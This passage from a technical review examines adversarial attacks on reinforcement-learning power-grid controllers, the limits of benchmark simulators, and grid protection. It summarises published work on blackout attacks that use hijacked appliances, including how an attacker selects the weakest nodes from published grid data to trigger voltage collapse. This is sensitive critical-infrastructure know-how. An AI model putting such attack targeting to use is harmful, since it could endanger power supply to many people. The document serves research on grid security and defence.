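Excess loss relative to the simple baseline, reco_powerline, ranges from about −5 points for rl_agnet to +24 for zenghsh3. Two learned agents lost less than the baseline and two lost more, so learning alone did not make a controller more vulnerable to these outages. Preparation for outages seems a better explanation, since zenghsh3 came from the competition without an opponent and lost the most. Omnes and colleagues caution that one such agent is too few for a firm conclusion.

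The result in the last row of the table follows from the competition's scoring rule, which assigns 0 to the do-nothing agent, −100 to an immediate blackout and 80 to a completed scenario. Even if the opponent halved the time that an unattended grid survived, the do-nothing agent would still score 0, so the score doesn't show how much damage the outages do on their own. All four learned agents scored between 19 and 61 points higher than the do-nothing agent under the same opponent, so in this test the learned controllers reduced the harm from the outages.

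*Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) also compared six controllers on the 36-substation grid, with an opponent that opens one of ten lines more or less at random. Each controller ran through 24 scenarios with 30 random seeds. The best rule-based controller, which simulates its available actions and picks the one that most relieves the most heavily loaded line, scored 48.90 on average. The learned agent scored 49.12, a difference well within chance (p = 0.85). An older expert system scored 26.45.

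Every run in that study included the opponent, so the results show how well each controller performed under attack but not how much the attack reduced its performance. The learned agent also followed hand-written rules for reconnecting lines and returning to the original layout, which may have made up for weaknesses in its policy. Still, a sophisticated rule-based controller did no better against line cuts than a learned one with similar help.

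The rule-based results are also weak evidence that N-1 planning helps. When the researchers made the controller prioritize actions that would keep the grid stable after a further outage, its score rose from 38.44 to 41.88. Returning to the original layout in calm periods raised it to 48.90. The N-1 gain is modest, but this controller checked for further outages only when a line was already close to its limit, whereas operators plan for them all the time.

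A better outcome measure would allow the do-nothing agent's result to vary. Van der Sar and colleagues test controllers on a 14-substation grid, including a do-nothing agent and a greedy one, which simulates every available action and takes the one with the best immediate result. They record the percentage of time steps that each controller survives and the percentage with an overload. An opponent can make the do-nothing agent survive fewer steps and spend more of them with an overload, so either measure can be used to compare how much the opponent harms the learned controller's result with how much it harms the do-nothing agent's.

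These grids are often under strain even without an attack. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) used the smallest Grid2Op network, which has five substations. With no opponent and no control actions, the grid got through only 3 of 20 week-long scenarios. On a benchmark like this, the grid will usually fail if an attack simply stops the controller from helping.

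### Victims that fail without an attack

Some of the controllers attacked in these experiments were poor to begin with. Pan and colleagues set zero as the score of an agent that does nothing on a grid with no adversary. Before any attack, the NANYANG agent scored 2.7 in the transfer tests, barely better than doing nothing. The D3QN agent scored −80.5 and lasted 128 of 864 steps, which means its own switching brought the grid down much sooner than inaction would have.

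We learn little about controllers that a utility might install by attacking an agent that already performs poorly. The attack can also look weaker than it is. The adversary trained against the KAIST agent lowered the D3QN agent's score by less than 11 points, to −91.2, because the score was already close to the minimum.

Adversaries also trained poorly against weak agents. The KAIST agent survived 444 steps against an adversary trained on the D3QN agent, but 55 steps under random outages in the main tests. The D3QN agent fails so quickly on its own that it probably gives an adversary few chances to learn which outages matter. When a trained adversary does little damage, the reason may therefore be the weak agent it trained against rather than the robustness of its target.

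Chen and colleagues' topology agent has the same problem in a more extreme form. It survived an average of 17.87 steps, or about an hour and a half, with true readings and 4.86 steps with falsified ones. For anyone who might use the agent, its short survival with true readings is more worrying than the further drop under attack.

At least one of the paper's figures for the runs with random noise must be a misprint or in a different unit. The paper gives a mean survival time of 14.41 steps and a standard deviation of 495.1 over 200 samples. Because survival times cannot be negative, 200 samples with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 204.

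A strong agent can perform poorly when the software around it changes. The original binbinchen agent took second place in its 2020 competition, but *Managing power grids through topology actions* reports that it performed poorly with all 30 seeds on a later version of Grid2Op. An attack tested on that version would have looked devastating, largely because the agent was already performing poorly.

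### Model-based control under the same false readings

The best evidence for a weakness specific to learned policies comes from voltage control. Chen and colleagues applied their observation attack to two learned agents and to a model predictive controller, a conventional design that uses a model of the grid to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. This controller's model was a simplified version of the simulated network.

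On the 39-bus network, the attack lowered the model predictive controller's mean reward from −1.41 to −2.44, a loss of 1.03. The PPO agent's fell from −2.91 to −15.44, a loss of 12.53. The excess loss is therefore

12.53 − 1.03 = 11.50 reward points.

Learned agents that performed well without an attack still had excess losses under attack. The A2C agent's unattacked reward of −1.42 was almost identical to the model predictive controller's, but its excess loss was 5.76. The PPO agent's result is weaker evidence because that agent was worse than the conventional controller even before the attack. On the six-bus network, however, both learned agents outperformed the conventional controller on true readings, and they still had excess losses of 5.72 for PPO and 2.69 for A2C.

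These results suggest that at least some of the damage comes from the learned controller and not just from the stressed grid. Each controller ran the same physical network, which the attacker did not touch, yet the learned policies lost several times as much reward as the model predictive controller. In a further test, the attacker tried to push one line towards its limit, and the model predictive controller also kept a wider average margin than either learned agent.

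It is less certain how far the result extends. The conventional controller had a model of the grid and the learned agents did not, so its advantage may come from that model rather than from the absence of learning. A learned controller that checked its actions against a grid model might close much of the gap. The attack may also have been better suited to the learned agents. Chen and colleagues explain how it queries the learned policies, but they do not detail how they adapted it to the model predictive controller. False readings tailored to that controller's model might have done more harm.

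The comparison also covers only voltage control with falsified measurements. It would be a mistake to apply the 11.50 points to line-disconnection attacks on topology agents, where the excess losses in the one rough comparison, from Omnes and colleagues, are positive in some cases and negative in others.

### Retraining the same agent

Pan and colleagues also kept the grid and the attack the same and changed only the policy. They trained the KAIST agent for 100 rounds as usual and then for another 100 while the trained adversary opened lines. Its average survival under that adversary rose from 46 steps to 333, or from under four hours to nearly 28. It also lasted longer against random outages (308 steps, up from 65), and with no attack it completed all ten scenarios, which the original agent had not.

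The additional training time does not seem to explain the gain, because agents trained against random outages did slightly worse against the trained adversary than the agent with no such training. Those trained on random outages survived only 24 steps, and those trained on weighted random outages survived 39. The agent had to practise on well-chosen outages to learn to handle them.

In one example, the adversary cut the same line under the original and the retrained agent. Under the original agent, another line was overloaded one step later, and the grid was losing stability after six steps. The retrained agent spread the flow better and kept the grid running. The early collapse was therefore partly due to the original policy, since better switching could have delayed or prevented it.

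The learned controller failed to rescue the grid, but a controller that did nothing might have failed in the same way. To show that the policy made matters worse, the researchers would have to show that it survived for less time than a do-nothing agent under the same cuts. The original agent's score of −76.5 under attack does not show this, because zero on their scale represents a do-nothing agent on a grid that nobody is attacking. Even the retrained agent lost the grid after little more than a third of the three days, and without a do-nothing agent tested under the same cuts, nobody can say how much longer any controller could have kept it running.

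## What do the benchmark simulators compute, and what do they leave out?

The survival times, overloads and voltage violations in most of these experiments come from quasi-static simulators. These simulators are sound for studying a line that overheats over twenty minutes, but not for studying the first few seconds after a wrong command or the loss of a line.

### One five-minute step in Grid2Op

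Grid2Op has four parts. One supplies demand and planned generation from stored time series, the backend solves the power flow, the agent chooses the actions, and a wrapper connects the other parts and applies the rules. Grid2Op's developers point out that the package contains no grid equations of its own, so the physics depends on which backend a researcher plugs in. Two papers that report Grid2Op results may therefore have modeled the physics differently.

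Suppose it is 18:00 in the simulated grid and one line is close to its limit. The agent has the observation from the 18:00 power flow and asks a gas-fired power station to produce 40 MW more. The time series then supply the demand and planned generation for 18:05, which the agent has not seen. A line may also go out for maintenance at this point, or an opponent may open one.

The simulator then checks that the action is legal under rules such as the limit on substation changes per step. A legal action can still overload a line.

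The wrapper also scales back requests that the power stations cannot meet. In Grid2Op's *Elements modeled in this environment and their main properties*, the developers give the output of each generator as

g = u + d,

where u is the planned output, d is the change that the simulator actually applies, and g is the result. The output has to stay between the generator's minimum and maximum, and it can change only by a fixed amount (the ramp limit) from one step to the next. On a grid without batteries or curtailed wind and solar power, the changes must also sum to zero across all generators, so that generation still matches demand.

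If the ramp limit is 10 MW per step and the plan already raises the station's output by 4 MW, only 6 of the requested 40 MW are added at 18:05. The simulator keeps the 40 MW as a target and searches at every step for the feasible set of changes closest to it. The ramp limit reduces the damage from a single falsified reading, because an agent that sees a true reading at 18:05 can cancel most of the change before it happens. Real power stations have ramp limits too, so including them does not make the simulated attack unrealistically weak. Switching actions have no ramp limit and take full effect within the step.

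The backend then solves the power flow for the new injections and layout. The wrapper opens any line that has been overloaded for too long. It ends the episode if a load or generator has lost its connection, if the grid has split, or if the equations have no solution. Otherwise the agent receives its reward and the 18:05 observation.

Grid2Op's developers write that it focuses on controls that a human could carry out today, roughly once a minute, and that it does not aim to simulate the much faster controls that are usually automatic. A backend that computes dynamics could add them. The developers also describe the package as a research testbed that nobody has tested in production. However, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) calls it a "high-fidelity, physics-based environment", which is fair for settled power flows but not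 for the way a grid moves from one settled state to the next.

### The power balance equations

The power flow rests on the fact that the power entering each bus must equal the power leaving it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, write this as two equations for every bus i:

pᵢ = vᵢ² Σⱼ gᵢⱼ − vᵢ Σⱼ vⱼ (gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

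qᵢ = −vᵢ² Σⱼ bᵢⱼ + vᵢ Σⱼ vⱼ (bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ − gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

(The paper has a plus sign before the last sine term, which appears to be a misprint, since the definition of electrical power gives a minus.)

- pᵢ is the active power produced at the bus minus the active power consumed there. Active power does the useful work, such as heating a room or turning a motor.
- qᵢ is the same balance for reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields in equipment. It does no net work, but it strongly affects voltage.
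- vᵢ is the size of the voltage at bus i, in per-unit.
- θᵢⱼ is the angle by which the alternating voltage at bus i runs ahead of the voltage at bus j. Active power flows mainly from buses that are ahead to buses that are behind.
- gᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ, the conductance and susceptance, describe how the line between the two buses conducts current.
- Σⱼ means a sum over all the buses j that have a direct line to bus i.

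At an ordinary bus, the simulator takes p and q as given and solves for v and θ. At a generator bus, it usually takes p and v as given, because the generator holds its voltage at a set value, and solves for q and θ. There is no formula for the answer, so the solver starts from a guess, computes how far the equations are from balancing, corrects the voltages and repeats until the mismatch is tiny.

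Neither equation contains time or frequency. When demand on a real grid exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. In a power flow calculation, a special "slack" bus supplies the missing power instead. If an attack causes a sudden shortage of generation, the simulation therefore misses the frequency drop and any damage it causes, however large the shortage is.

### What a faster backend gives up

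Training an agent takes a very large number of power flows, so many researchers want a fast solver. The developers of lightsim2grid, a widely available option, built it mainly as a quick backend for Grid2Op. According to its *Disclaimer*, lightsim2grid computes only steady-state power flow, does not enforce reactive power limits on generators, and does not model converters between alternating and direct current. It also keeps each transformer's tap ratio fixed, so the ratio between input and output voltage stays where the user set it at the start. The developers recommend other tools to anyone who needs state-of-the-art power flow analysis.

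Lightsim2grid doesn't limit generators' reactive power, which probably hides damage from line-disconnection attacks. When an attacker opens a line, the remaining lines carry more current and consume more reactive power, which nearby generators must supply to hold their voltage. The voltage falls once a real generator reaches its limit, but in lightsim2grid the generator supplies whatever is needed to keep the voltage constant.

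Simulating a grid with fixed taps could make an attack look more or less harmful than it would be on a real grid. An automatic tap changer might correct a low voltage within a minute or so, and a simulation without one would exaggerate the attack's effect. But when a grid is close to voltage collapse, tap changers can worsen the problem, because raising the customers' voltage also raises their demand.

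### Simulators of local networks

The volt-var experiments used other simulators, which model distribution feeders, where quasi-static simulation is a more natural choice. *PowerGym* (Fan, Lee and Wang, 2021) describes quasi-static problems as typical of distribution systems and dynamic problems as typical of transmission systems. If this is right, leaving out dynamics is a bigger problem for the topology results than for the volt-var results.

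PowerGym has feeders with 13, 34, 123 and 8,500 nodes. The agent switches capacitors on or off, sets each voltage regulator to one of 33 positions, and charges or discharges batteries. OpenDSS, a power flow program from the Electric Power Research Institute, then solves for voltages and currents on each phase separately. By default the agent acts once an hour for 24 hours. A false reading at 18:00 can therefore leave a capacitor in the wrong position until 19:00, whereas a controller that ran every few minutes could correct it sooner. The hourly step also limits the attacker to 24 chances a day to mislead the agent.

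PowerGym has no terminal state, so an episode always runs for its full length, even if the voltages are far outside their limits. An attack in PowerGym therefore cannot cause a blackout. It can only lower the reward and raise the number of voltage violations, as in Chung and Zhang's experiments.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MAPDN, gives each group of solar panels its own agent. Its three networks match those in Li and colleagues' voltage tasks and range from 6 agents on 33 buses to 38 agents on 322 buses. Every three minutes, each agent chooses how much reactive power its inverter should inject or absorb, and the pandapower solver computes the voltages. Wang and colleagues assume that the network settles in far less than three minutes.

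The inverters limit how much damage a misled agent can do. Each inverter's capacity is 20 percent above its panels' maximum output, and the reactive power it can provide is √(s² − p²), where s is that capacity and p is the active power from the panels. On the 33-bus network, the agents may use at most 80 percent of this. In full sun, an inverter on panels with a maximum of 1 MW can inject or absorb about 0.53 Mvar (megavolt-amperes reactive, the unit of reactive power). At night it can inject or absorb 0.96 Mvar, so an agent misled by falsified readings could do more damage then.

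MAPDN also connects the feeder to a main grid with constant voltage and unlimited power, so even an attacker who controlled all 38 inverters could not pull down the voltage upstream. This assumption is reasonable for an attack on one feeder but not for an attack on hundreds at once, where the simulation would leave out most of the damage.

Henry and Ernst (2021) designed *Gym-ANM* to "abstract away most of the complex dynamics" so that people without a background in power systems could use it. At each step, the software draws new values for demand and available renewable power. It adjusts the agent's action to one that the equipment can perform, then updates voltages, flows and stored energy. The action takes effect immediately, and all power injections then stay constant until the next step.

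Gym-ANM's reward adds up energy losses and penalties for broken limits, but it cannot fall below a set floor. If the floor is −100, an overload that would score −150 and a far worse one that would score −1,500 both count as −100. Researchers who report only the mean reward may therefore understate the worst results of an attack.

| Simulator | Solver | Time step | Controls | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
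| Grid2Op with lightsim2grid | Steady-state power flow | Usually 5 minutes | Line and substation switching, generator output, storage | Dynamics, generator reactive limits, tap changes |
| PowerGym | OpenDSS | 1 hour by default | Capacitors, regulator taps, batteries | Everything within the hour, any form of collapse |
| MAPDN | pandapower | 3 minutes | Reactive power of solar inverters | Settling time, cost of frequent changes, effects on the main grid |
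| Gym-ANM | Built-in steady-state power flow | Adjustable | Generators and storage | Delay after an action, changes in injections within a step |

### A wrong command on a single line

A network with two buses is enough to show what these simulators report after a wrong action. One bus connects to the main grid and stays at 1.0 per-unit. A line runs from it to a second bus with a solar inverter. Wang and colleagues approximate the voltage drop along such a line as

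Δv = (r·p + x·q) / v,

where p and q are the net active and reactive power consumed at the second bus, v is the voltage there, r is the line's resistance and x is its reactance, the opposition to alternating current that comes from the line's magnetic field.

Suppose x is 0.2 per-unit and a false reading makes the agent inject 0.1 per-unit of reactive power when it should inject none. With v close to 1, the voltage rises by about 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The full equations for a line without resistance give a voltage of 1.0196, so the approximation is good. MAPDN permits voltages from 0.95 to 1.05, so a rise of 0.02 from 1.00 uses two fifths of the margin, but the same rise from 1.04 causes a violation.

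An attacker could also alternate the false readings so that the inverter injects 0.1 at one step and absorbs 0.1 at the next. The voltage at the bus then jumps between about 1.02 and 0.98, up to 480 times a day with three-minute steps. Both voltages are within the limits, so MAPDN's main measure of success, the share of steps in which all voltages are in range, stays at 100 percent.

The reward hardly changes either, because it penalises the distance from 1.0 and the amount of reactive power, and both are almost the same whether the inverter injects or absorbs. An inverter that reverses itself all day scores about as well as one with a constant error of 0.1.

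On a working feeder, someone would probably notice if an attacker kept reversing a controller's commands. The voltage would take time to settle after each reversal, and other devices might respond to the swings and then to each other. Measurements and commands would also arrive late, which can make a controller correct an error that no longer exists. The simulation leaves out these effects because it computes only the settled value at each step. It also can't represent an attacker who reverses the command every ten seconds. It therefore probably underestimates the damage from attacks that rely on repetition or timing.

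The simulators handle wear on equipment unevenly. PowerGym penalizes the agent every time it moves a device. On the 123-bus feeder, the default penalty for switching one capacitor is 1/33 of a point, about the same as the penalty for losing another 0.3 percent of total power. If an attack made all four capacitors switch every hour for a day, the agent would lose 2.9 points, but the simulated capacitors would never fail, however often they switched.

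Grid2Op makes an agent wait between changes to the same line, partly to avoid degrading equipment. This stops an attacker from making the agent switch one line back and forth at every step. How often operators can safely switch a component is still debated, according to *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025).

### When the equations have no solution

Grid2Op ends an episode when the power flow equations have no solution, and papers count this as a blackout. But a missing solution only means that no set of voltages satisfies the equations for the demand the simulator has fixed, not that customers lose power.

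If customers who consume active power but no reactive power replace the inverter on the same line (x = 0.2), the equations give a voltage of 0.80 at a demand of 2.4 per-unit. The line can deliver at most 1/(2x) = 2.5 per-unit, so at a demand of 2.6 the equations have no solution and the episode ends.

A real grid would behave differently at both levels. Many devices draw less power when the voltage falls. If the customers at the end of the line had only simple electric heaters, with a combined demand of 2.6 at normal voltage, the voltage would settle at 0.89 and the heaters would draw 2.05. The rooms would be colder and the voltage well outside its limits, but nobody would be cut off. The simulator holds demand constant, so it would report a collapse and exaggerate the attack's effect.

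At a demand of 2.4, the simulator makes the opposite error. The equations still have a solution, so the simulated grid survives, but a voltage of 0.80 is low enough to stall motors and trip equipment, and a real network might well lose customers. Grid2Op's developers mention voltage-monitoring protection only as a possible addition.

A solver can also fail for numerical reasons. It starts from a guess, and if the guess is poor, it may not find a solution that exists. This is more likely when the grid is heavily stressed, which is also when attacks succeed. Even when the solver finds a solution, the real grid might not reach it. After a line opens, the power flow may give acceptable voltages for the new layout even though the real generators would lose synchronism during the transition.

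If the network exceeds its loading capacity, MAPDN returns to the previous state, ends the episode and gives a reward of −200. This penalty is much larger than any ordinary voltage penalty. With the simplest of the benchmark's three penalty functions, agents would lose only 12 points for voltage over a full 240-step episode with every bus exactly at the 5 percent limit. The mean reward under attack may therefore depend mostly on how many episodes ended early.

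### The choices open to a misled agent

An attack on an agent's observations can do only as much harm as the agent's available actions allow. RL2Grid, which Marchesini and colleagues developed with grid operators, turns Grid2Op's networks into 39 standard tasks with month-long episodes. To build the topology tasks, they simulated switching actions under normal conditions and ranked them by how long the grid survived. The easiest level offers only the 50 top-ranked actions, while the hardest level on the 36-substation network offers 66,978.

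An agent limited to the 50 safest actions cannot choose the most dangerous ones, whatever readings it receives. If an attack on such an agent does little damage, the reason may be the short list rather than the agent's policy, so the result may not hold for an agent with a longer list. A utility could also limit an agent's actions in this way as a defence.

Grid2Op also gives agents some options that operators lack. Marchesini and colleagues note that operators cannot connect every element to every busbar. Some harmful layouts that a misled agent creates in the simulator may therefore be impossible in a real substation. Some layouts that a good agent uses to save the grid may be impossible too, so the net effect is hard to judge.

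Other simplifications exaggerate the damage by removing remedies that real operators have. Agents in Grid2Op can observe demand but not change it, so they cannot disconnect a few customers to keep the rest supplied. In RL2Grid, a line that stays overloaded for more than two steps, or ten minutes, goes out of service. Marchesini and colleagues concede that this does not fully match practice, because operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. After an attack, a control room would probably take expensive action before a third step passed.

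Agents in RL2Grid often fail even without an attack, as the weak victims in earlier studies did. A standard PPO agent limited to the 50 safest actions kept the 36-substation grid running for 6 percent of the month, or less than two days. A version that also followed a rule for restoring the original layout reached 29 percent. These runs included maintenance and random line outages.

### Faults that last a fraction of a second

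Some learned controllers have been trained on dynamic simulations, mostly for emergencies. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) trained agents to disconnect customers after a short circuit, using the IEEE 39-bus network and the dynamic simulator GridPACK. The short circuit begins one second into the simulation and lasts 0.15 or 0.28 seconds. The agent sees the voltages at four buses, and each action can disconnect up to 20 percent of the original load at each of three buses.

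The agent has to meet a recovery standard that requires voltages to return to 0.8 per-unit within 0.33 seconds after the fault clears, 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. One Grid2Op step is about 900 times as long as the 0.33-second window.

Vu and colleagues compared an agent from an earlier training method with one trained to respect a safety constraint. After a 0.15-second fault at one bus, the earlier agent failed the voltage recovery standard because three of the four observed buses did not reach 0.9 per unit in time and two did not reach 0.95 in time. The new agent met the standard at all four. If the slow voltages eventually recovered, a power flow computed five minutes later would not reveal the failure, because it would show acceptable voltages under both agents.

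This study had no attacker, but it shows that delaying the agent's response by one second in an emergency would be enough to violate the standard. Wan and colleagues attacked emergency controllers that perform the same kind of task, but nearly all other attack results come from simulators that cannot represent a one-second delay.

New benchmarks have done little to change this. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) has five tasks, with time steps of 5 or 30 minutes. Its transmission task uses a simplified "DC" power flow, which treats every voltage as normal and ignores reactive power, so an attack cannot cause low voltage. Its main advance is speed, because the whole simulation runs on graphics processors. *PowerZooJax* names ANDES-Gym as an earlier environment that supports dynamic simulation.

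Benchmark designers prefer to simulate settled states largely because doing so takes less computing time. The PowerZooJax paper reports that training and testing the baseline agents for MARL2Grid-TR, a recent quasi-static benchmark, took roughly 120,000 processor hours. A dynamic simulation with 5-millisecond steps would have to compute 60,000 steps for every five-minute decision, whereas Grid2Op needs one power flow or a few.

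## Would protection and automatic controls stop the damage or spread it?

When a controller on a working grid gives a bad command, other equipment responds within seconds. Relays open overloaded lines, generators change their output, and automatic schemes may cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied. Most of this equipment acts on its own local measurements, which an attacker who falsifies the controller's readings doesn't necessarily change.

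The benchmark simulators leave out almost all protection and automatic controls. This can make an attack look more or less damaging than it would be on a real grid, depending on whether the bad command mainly upsets line flows, voltage, or the balance between generation and demand.

### What happens after a bad command

If falsified readings lead an agent to open a healthy line, an interlock would probably not block the command. Interlocks prevent switching operations that would endanger people or equipment, such as earthing a live conductor. They check the positions of nearby switches but not power flows elsewhere on the grid.

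Once the line is open, its power moves to neighbouring lines, where overcurrent relays measure the current. The larger the overload, the sooner the relay opens the line. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, use a manufacturer's equation for the delay in seconds:

T = 0.14 × M / ((I / I₀)^0.02 − 1)

I is the current, I₀ is the current above which the relay starts timing, and M is a multiplier. The grid operator chooses I₀ and M. Huang and colleagues set I₀ to twice the line's limit and M to 0.05. A line at three times its limit then opens after 0.9 seconds, and a line at 2.2 times its limit opens after 3.7 seconds. A line at 1.5 times its limit stays in service because its current is below I₀.

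Transmission lines also have distance relays, which detect short circuits. The relay divides the voltage by the current and opens the line if the result is very low. Heavy load at low voltage also lowers the result, so the relay can open a line that has no fault, when the grid badly needs that line.

Each large generator has a governor, which automatically adjusts its active power when the frequency changes, and a voltage regulator, which automatically adjusts its reactive power to hold the voltage. The regulator can therefore offset part of the effect of a bad voltage command until the generator reaches its reactive power limit.

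If frequency keeps falling, under-frequency load shedding disconnects customers in stages. On the 60 Hz grid that Huang and colleagues studied, relays disconnect 5 percent of load at 59.3 Hz, a total of 15 percent at 58.9 Hz and a total of 25 percent at 58.3 Hz. This is meant to stop the fall before generators disconnect to prevent damage, which happens after two seconds at 58 Hz and immediately at 57.5 Hz. Under-voltage load shedding disconnects customers when voltage is low, usually after a delay. With Huang and colleagues' settings, a bus at 72 percent of normal voltage loses load after five seconds.

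Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters. An inverter's ride-through settings determine how far and for how long voltage or frequency can move from normal before the inverter disconnects. Narrow settings protect the inverter but can remove generation when the grid is already in trouble.

### How Grid2Op emulates line protection

Grid2Op has a simple version of overcurrent protection. According to Grid2Op's *Parameters*, a line opens after two time steps above its thermal limit, or ten minutes with the usual five-minute step. It opens immediately if its flow exceeds a higher threshold, which is twice the limit in the documentation's example. After either disconnection, the line stays out for ten steps by default, or 50 minutes. Researchers can change all these values or turn the protection off, so two papers on the same network may have used different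 rules.

This rule agrees reasonably well with the relay equation for severe overloads. Both open a line at three times its limit almost at once. For moderate overloads, Grid2Op is harsher. It opens a line at one and a half times its limit after ten minutes, but the relay that Huang and colleagues modelled would never open it. They point out that an overloaded line sags but keeps working, and that operators may use the extra capacity in an emergency. The sagging line could still touch a tree and short-circuit, so a ten-minute limit has some justification. But an attack that causes many moderate overloads is probably more likely to end a run in Grid2Op than to cause an outage on a real grid.

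None of Grid2Op's parameters covers load shedding, distance relays, or generators that disconnect because of abnormal frequency or voltage. By default, Grid2Op also doesn't end an episode when the generators that balance the power flow change their output faster than real generators could. Version 1.11.0 added an option to end the episode in that case. Without it, the simulated grid can survive a surge in demand on a generator that a real generator could not have met.

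### How quickly frequency falls

Load shedding and generator protection both respond to frequency, and a quasi-static simulation has no frequency to respond to. The swing equation gives the time scale. The rotating parts of generators store kinetic energy, and the inertia constant H is the number of seconds for which that energy could supply the generators' full rated power. When demand exceeds generation, the shortfall comes out of this store and the machines slow down. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a 1 percent fall in speed releases about 2 percent of the energy. This is why the equation has a 2 in it:

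df/dt = −(ΔP × f₀) / (2H)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the missing power as a share of the generators' rating. If a 50 Hz system with H = 4 seconds loses 5 percent of its generation, the initial change is

df/dt = −(0.05 × 50) / (2 × 4) ≈ −0.31 Hz per second.

If nothing responds, frequency falls to 49 Hz in about 3.2 seconds, or 1.6 seconds with half the inertia. Automatic load shedding begins at that frequency in continental Europe. The benchmark computes a power flow only every five minutes, so the whole event, including any recovery, fits between two of them.

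On a real grid, governors start to respond within seconds, and operators hold generating capacity in reserve. According to Huang and colleagues, Texas always has at least 2,700 MW of reserves in case two nuclear units fail together. If a misled agent isolates one small power station, Grid2Op ends the episode as a blackout, but on most real grids the frequency would dip and recover.

### Blackouts from hijacked appliances

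The closest precedent for adding protection to a simulated grid attack is research on attackers who take over internet-connected air conditioners, heaters and car chargers and switch them on or off together. This attack doesn't involve learned controllers. Three groups of researchers studied it with increasingly detailed models, and their conclusions shifted one way and then back.

In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated five versions of an attack that uses hacked appliances to change electricity demand, and found that the worst could cause large-scale blackouts. Huang and colleagues summarise the results: a 30 percent rise in demand disconnected every generator in a nine-bus model of the western North American grid, while a 1 percent rise in a 3,120-bus model of the Polish grid caused 263 lines to fail and affected 86 percent of the load. An attacker would need to control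 about 210,000 air conditioners to produce that 1 percent rise.

Soltan and colleagues simulated frequency on one network and line flows on another, so neither simulation showed how frequency and line flows interact. Their line model also removed any line as soon as it exceeded its rated capacity.

Huang and colleagues first showed how much this matters on the nine-bus network. They raised every load by 15 percent and computed the outcome in three ways:

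- With only a power flow, one line became overloaded and opened.
- With frequency and generator protection but no load shedding, all three generators disconnected and the whole grid blacked out.
- With load shedding as well, relays cut off 15 percent of the load, frequency recovered, and every line and generator stayed in service.

Adding some of the protection therefore made the attack look worse than it did with only a power flow, and adding the rest made it look much milder. Adding generator protection alone to Grid2Op could easily make its estimate of the damage less accurate.

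Huang and colleagues then used a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses. They could not name the grid because of an agreement with its operator. They combined a dynamic simulation with power flows and calculated when each relay would act. The attacker controlled the same share of load everywhere and switched it instantly.

| Sudden change in demand | Automatic response | Result |
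|---|---|---|
| +1% | No protection acts | Frequency falls to 59.875 Hz and settles |
| +10% | 5% of load shed | Frequency settles, no additional overloaded lines |
| +10%, then a drop of about twice that | Load shedding after the rise | Frequency overshoots and settles near 61.7 Hz |
| +30% | Three stages of load shedding, 25% in total | Parts of the grid drift to different frequencies |
| −30% | Generators with 25% of output disconnect | Frequency returns to about 60 Hz |

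A 10 percent rise would require more than eight million air conditioners, and a 30 percent rise about 24 million. No attack in the table caused a complete blackout, but several cut off customers, so protection changed the kind of harm more than it removed it. An operator would count losing 5 percent of load, about 4,100 MW on a grid of this size, as a serious incident.

The 10 percent case is also a check on the swing equation. With H = 4 seconds, frequency would start to fall at 0.75 Hz per second and reach the first load-shedding level in just under a second. In the simulation, frequency took about 2.5 seconds to reach that level. The governors probably account for part of the difference, and the real grid may have had more inertia.

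Two of the results are less reassuring than Huang and colleagues suggest. After demand rose and fell, frequency settled near 61.7 Hz, and they note that generators disconnect immediately only at 61.8 Hz. But under their settings, generators also disconnect after 30 seconds at or above 61.6 Hz, so some would have disconnected unless something lowered the frequency within that time. In the 30 percent case, the different parts of the grid had stopped drifting apart by the end of the simulation but had not come back together, which leaves the grid more vulnerable to another disturbance.

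Huang and colleagues also disagreed with Soltan and colleagues about the Polish grid. A 1 percent rise in demand in Texas would be about 700 MW, roughly a quarter of the reserves there. A grid that collapses after a disturbance of that size would not survive the loss of a large power station either, so they concluded that the Polish model was not N-1 secure. But the same argument limits their own results, which assume N-1 security and protection that works properly. They acknowledge that some real blackouts began when a badly configured device failed to act in a grid that operators believed was secure.

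### A better-informed attacker

Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) agreed in *MaDIoT 2.0* that protection usually defeats an attack spread evenly over the grid, but they changed where and when the attacker strikes. They simulated the IEEE 39-bus network, which has ten generators and a load of about 6,100 MW, with a commercial dynamic simulator. Their model included voltage regulators, distance relays and several other protections that they say Huang and colleagues had left out.

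The attacker estimates which nodes are closest to voltage collapse, using a map of the network and power data that grid operators publish every few minutes. One method looks for the lowest voltages. The other, which works better, calculates how sensitive each node's voltage is to a change in reactive power. The attacker then switches on appliances at the weakest nodes, typically three close together, but only if the calculation predicts a collapse.

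Distant generators can't deliver enough power to the weak area. Load shedding fails to fix this because the relays disconnect customers evenly across the whole grid, so most of the reduction in demand happens where it isn't needed. In one of the simulated attacks, voltages collapsed within seconds, and the whole grid was down after about ten seconds.

Shekari and colleagues report success rates of 91 percent for the better method and 67 percent for the other. These seem to be F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted blackouts that happen with the share of possible blackouts that the attacker finds, so they don't mean that 91 percent of attempts succeed. Only the best five or six of the 9,139 possible sets of three nodes gave the attacker a reasonable chance, so location is essential. Good data also matters, because an average error of 5 percent in the published figures made the better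 method about 26 percent less effective.

The attack is also small relative to the grid. The attacker controls 150,000 appliances of 3 kW each, or about 3,850 per node. Switching on only those at three nodes adds about 35 MW, less than 0.6 percent of the test grid's load. An average generator on this grid supplies about 610 MW.

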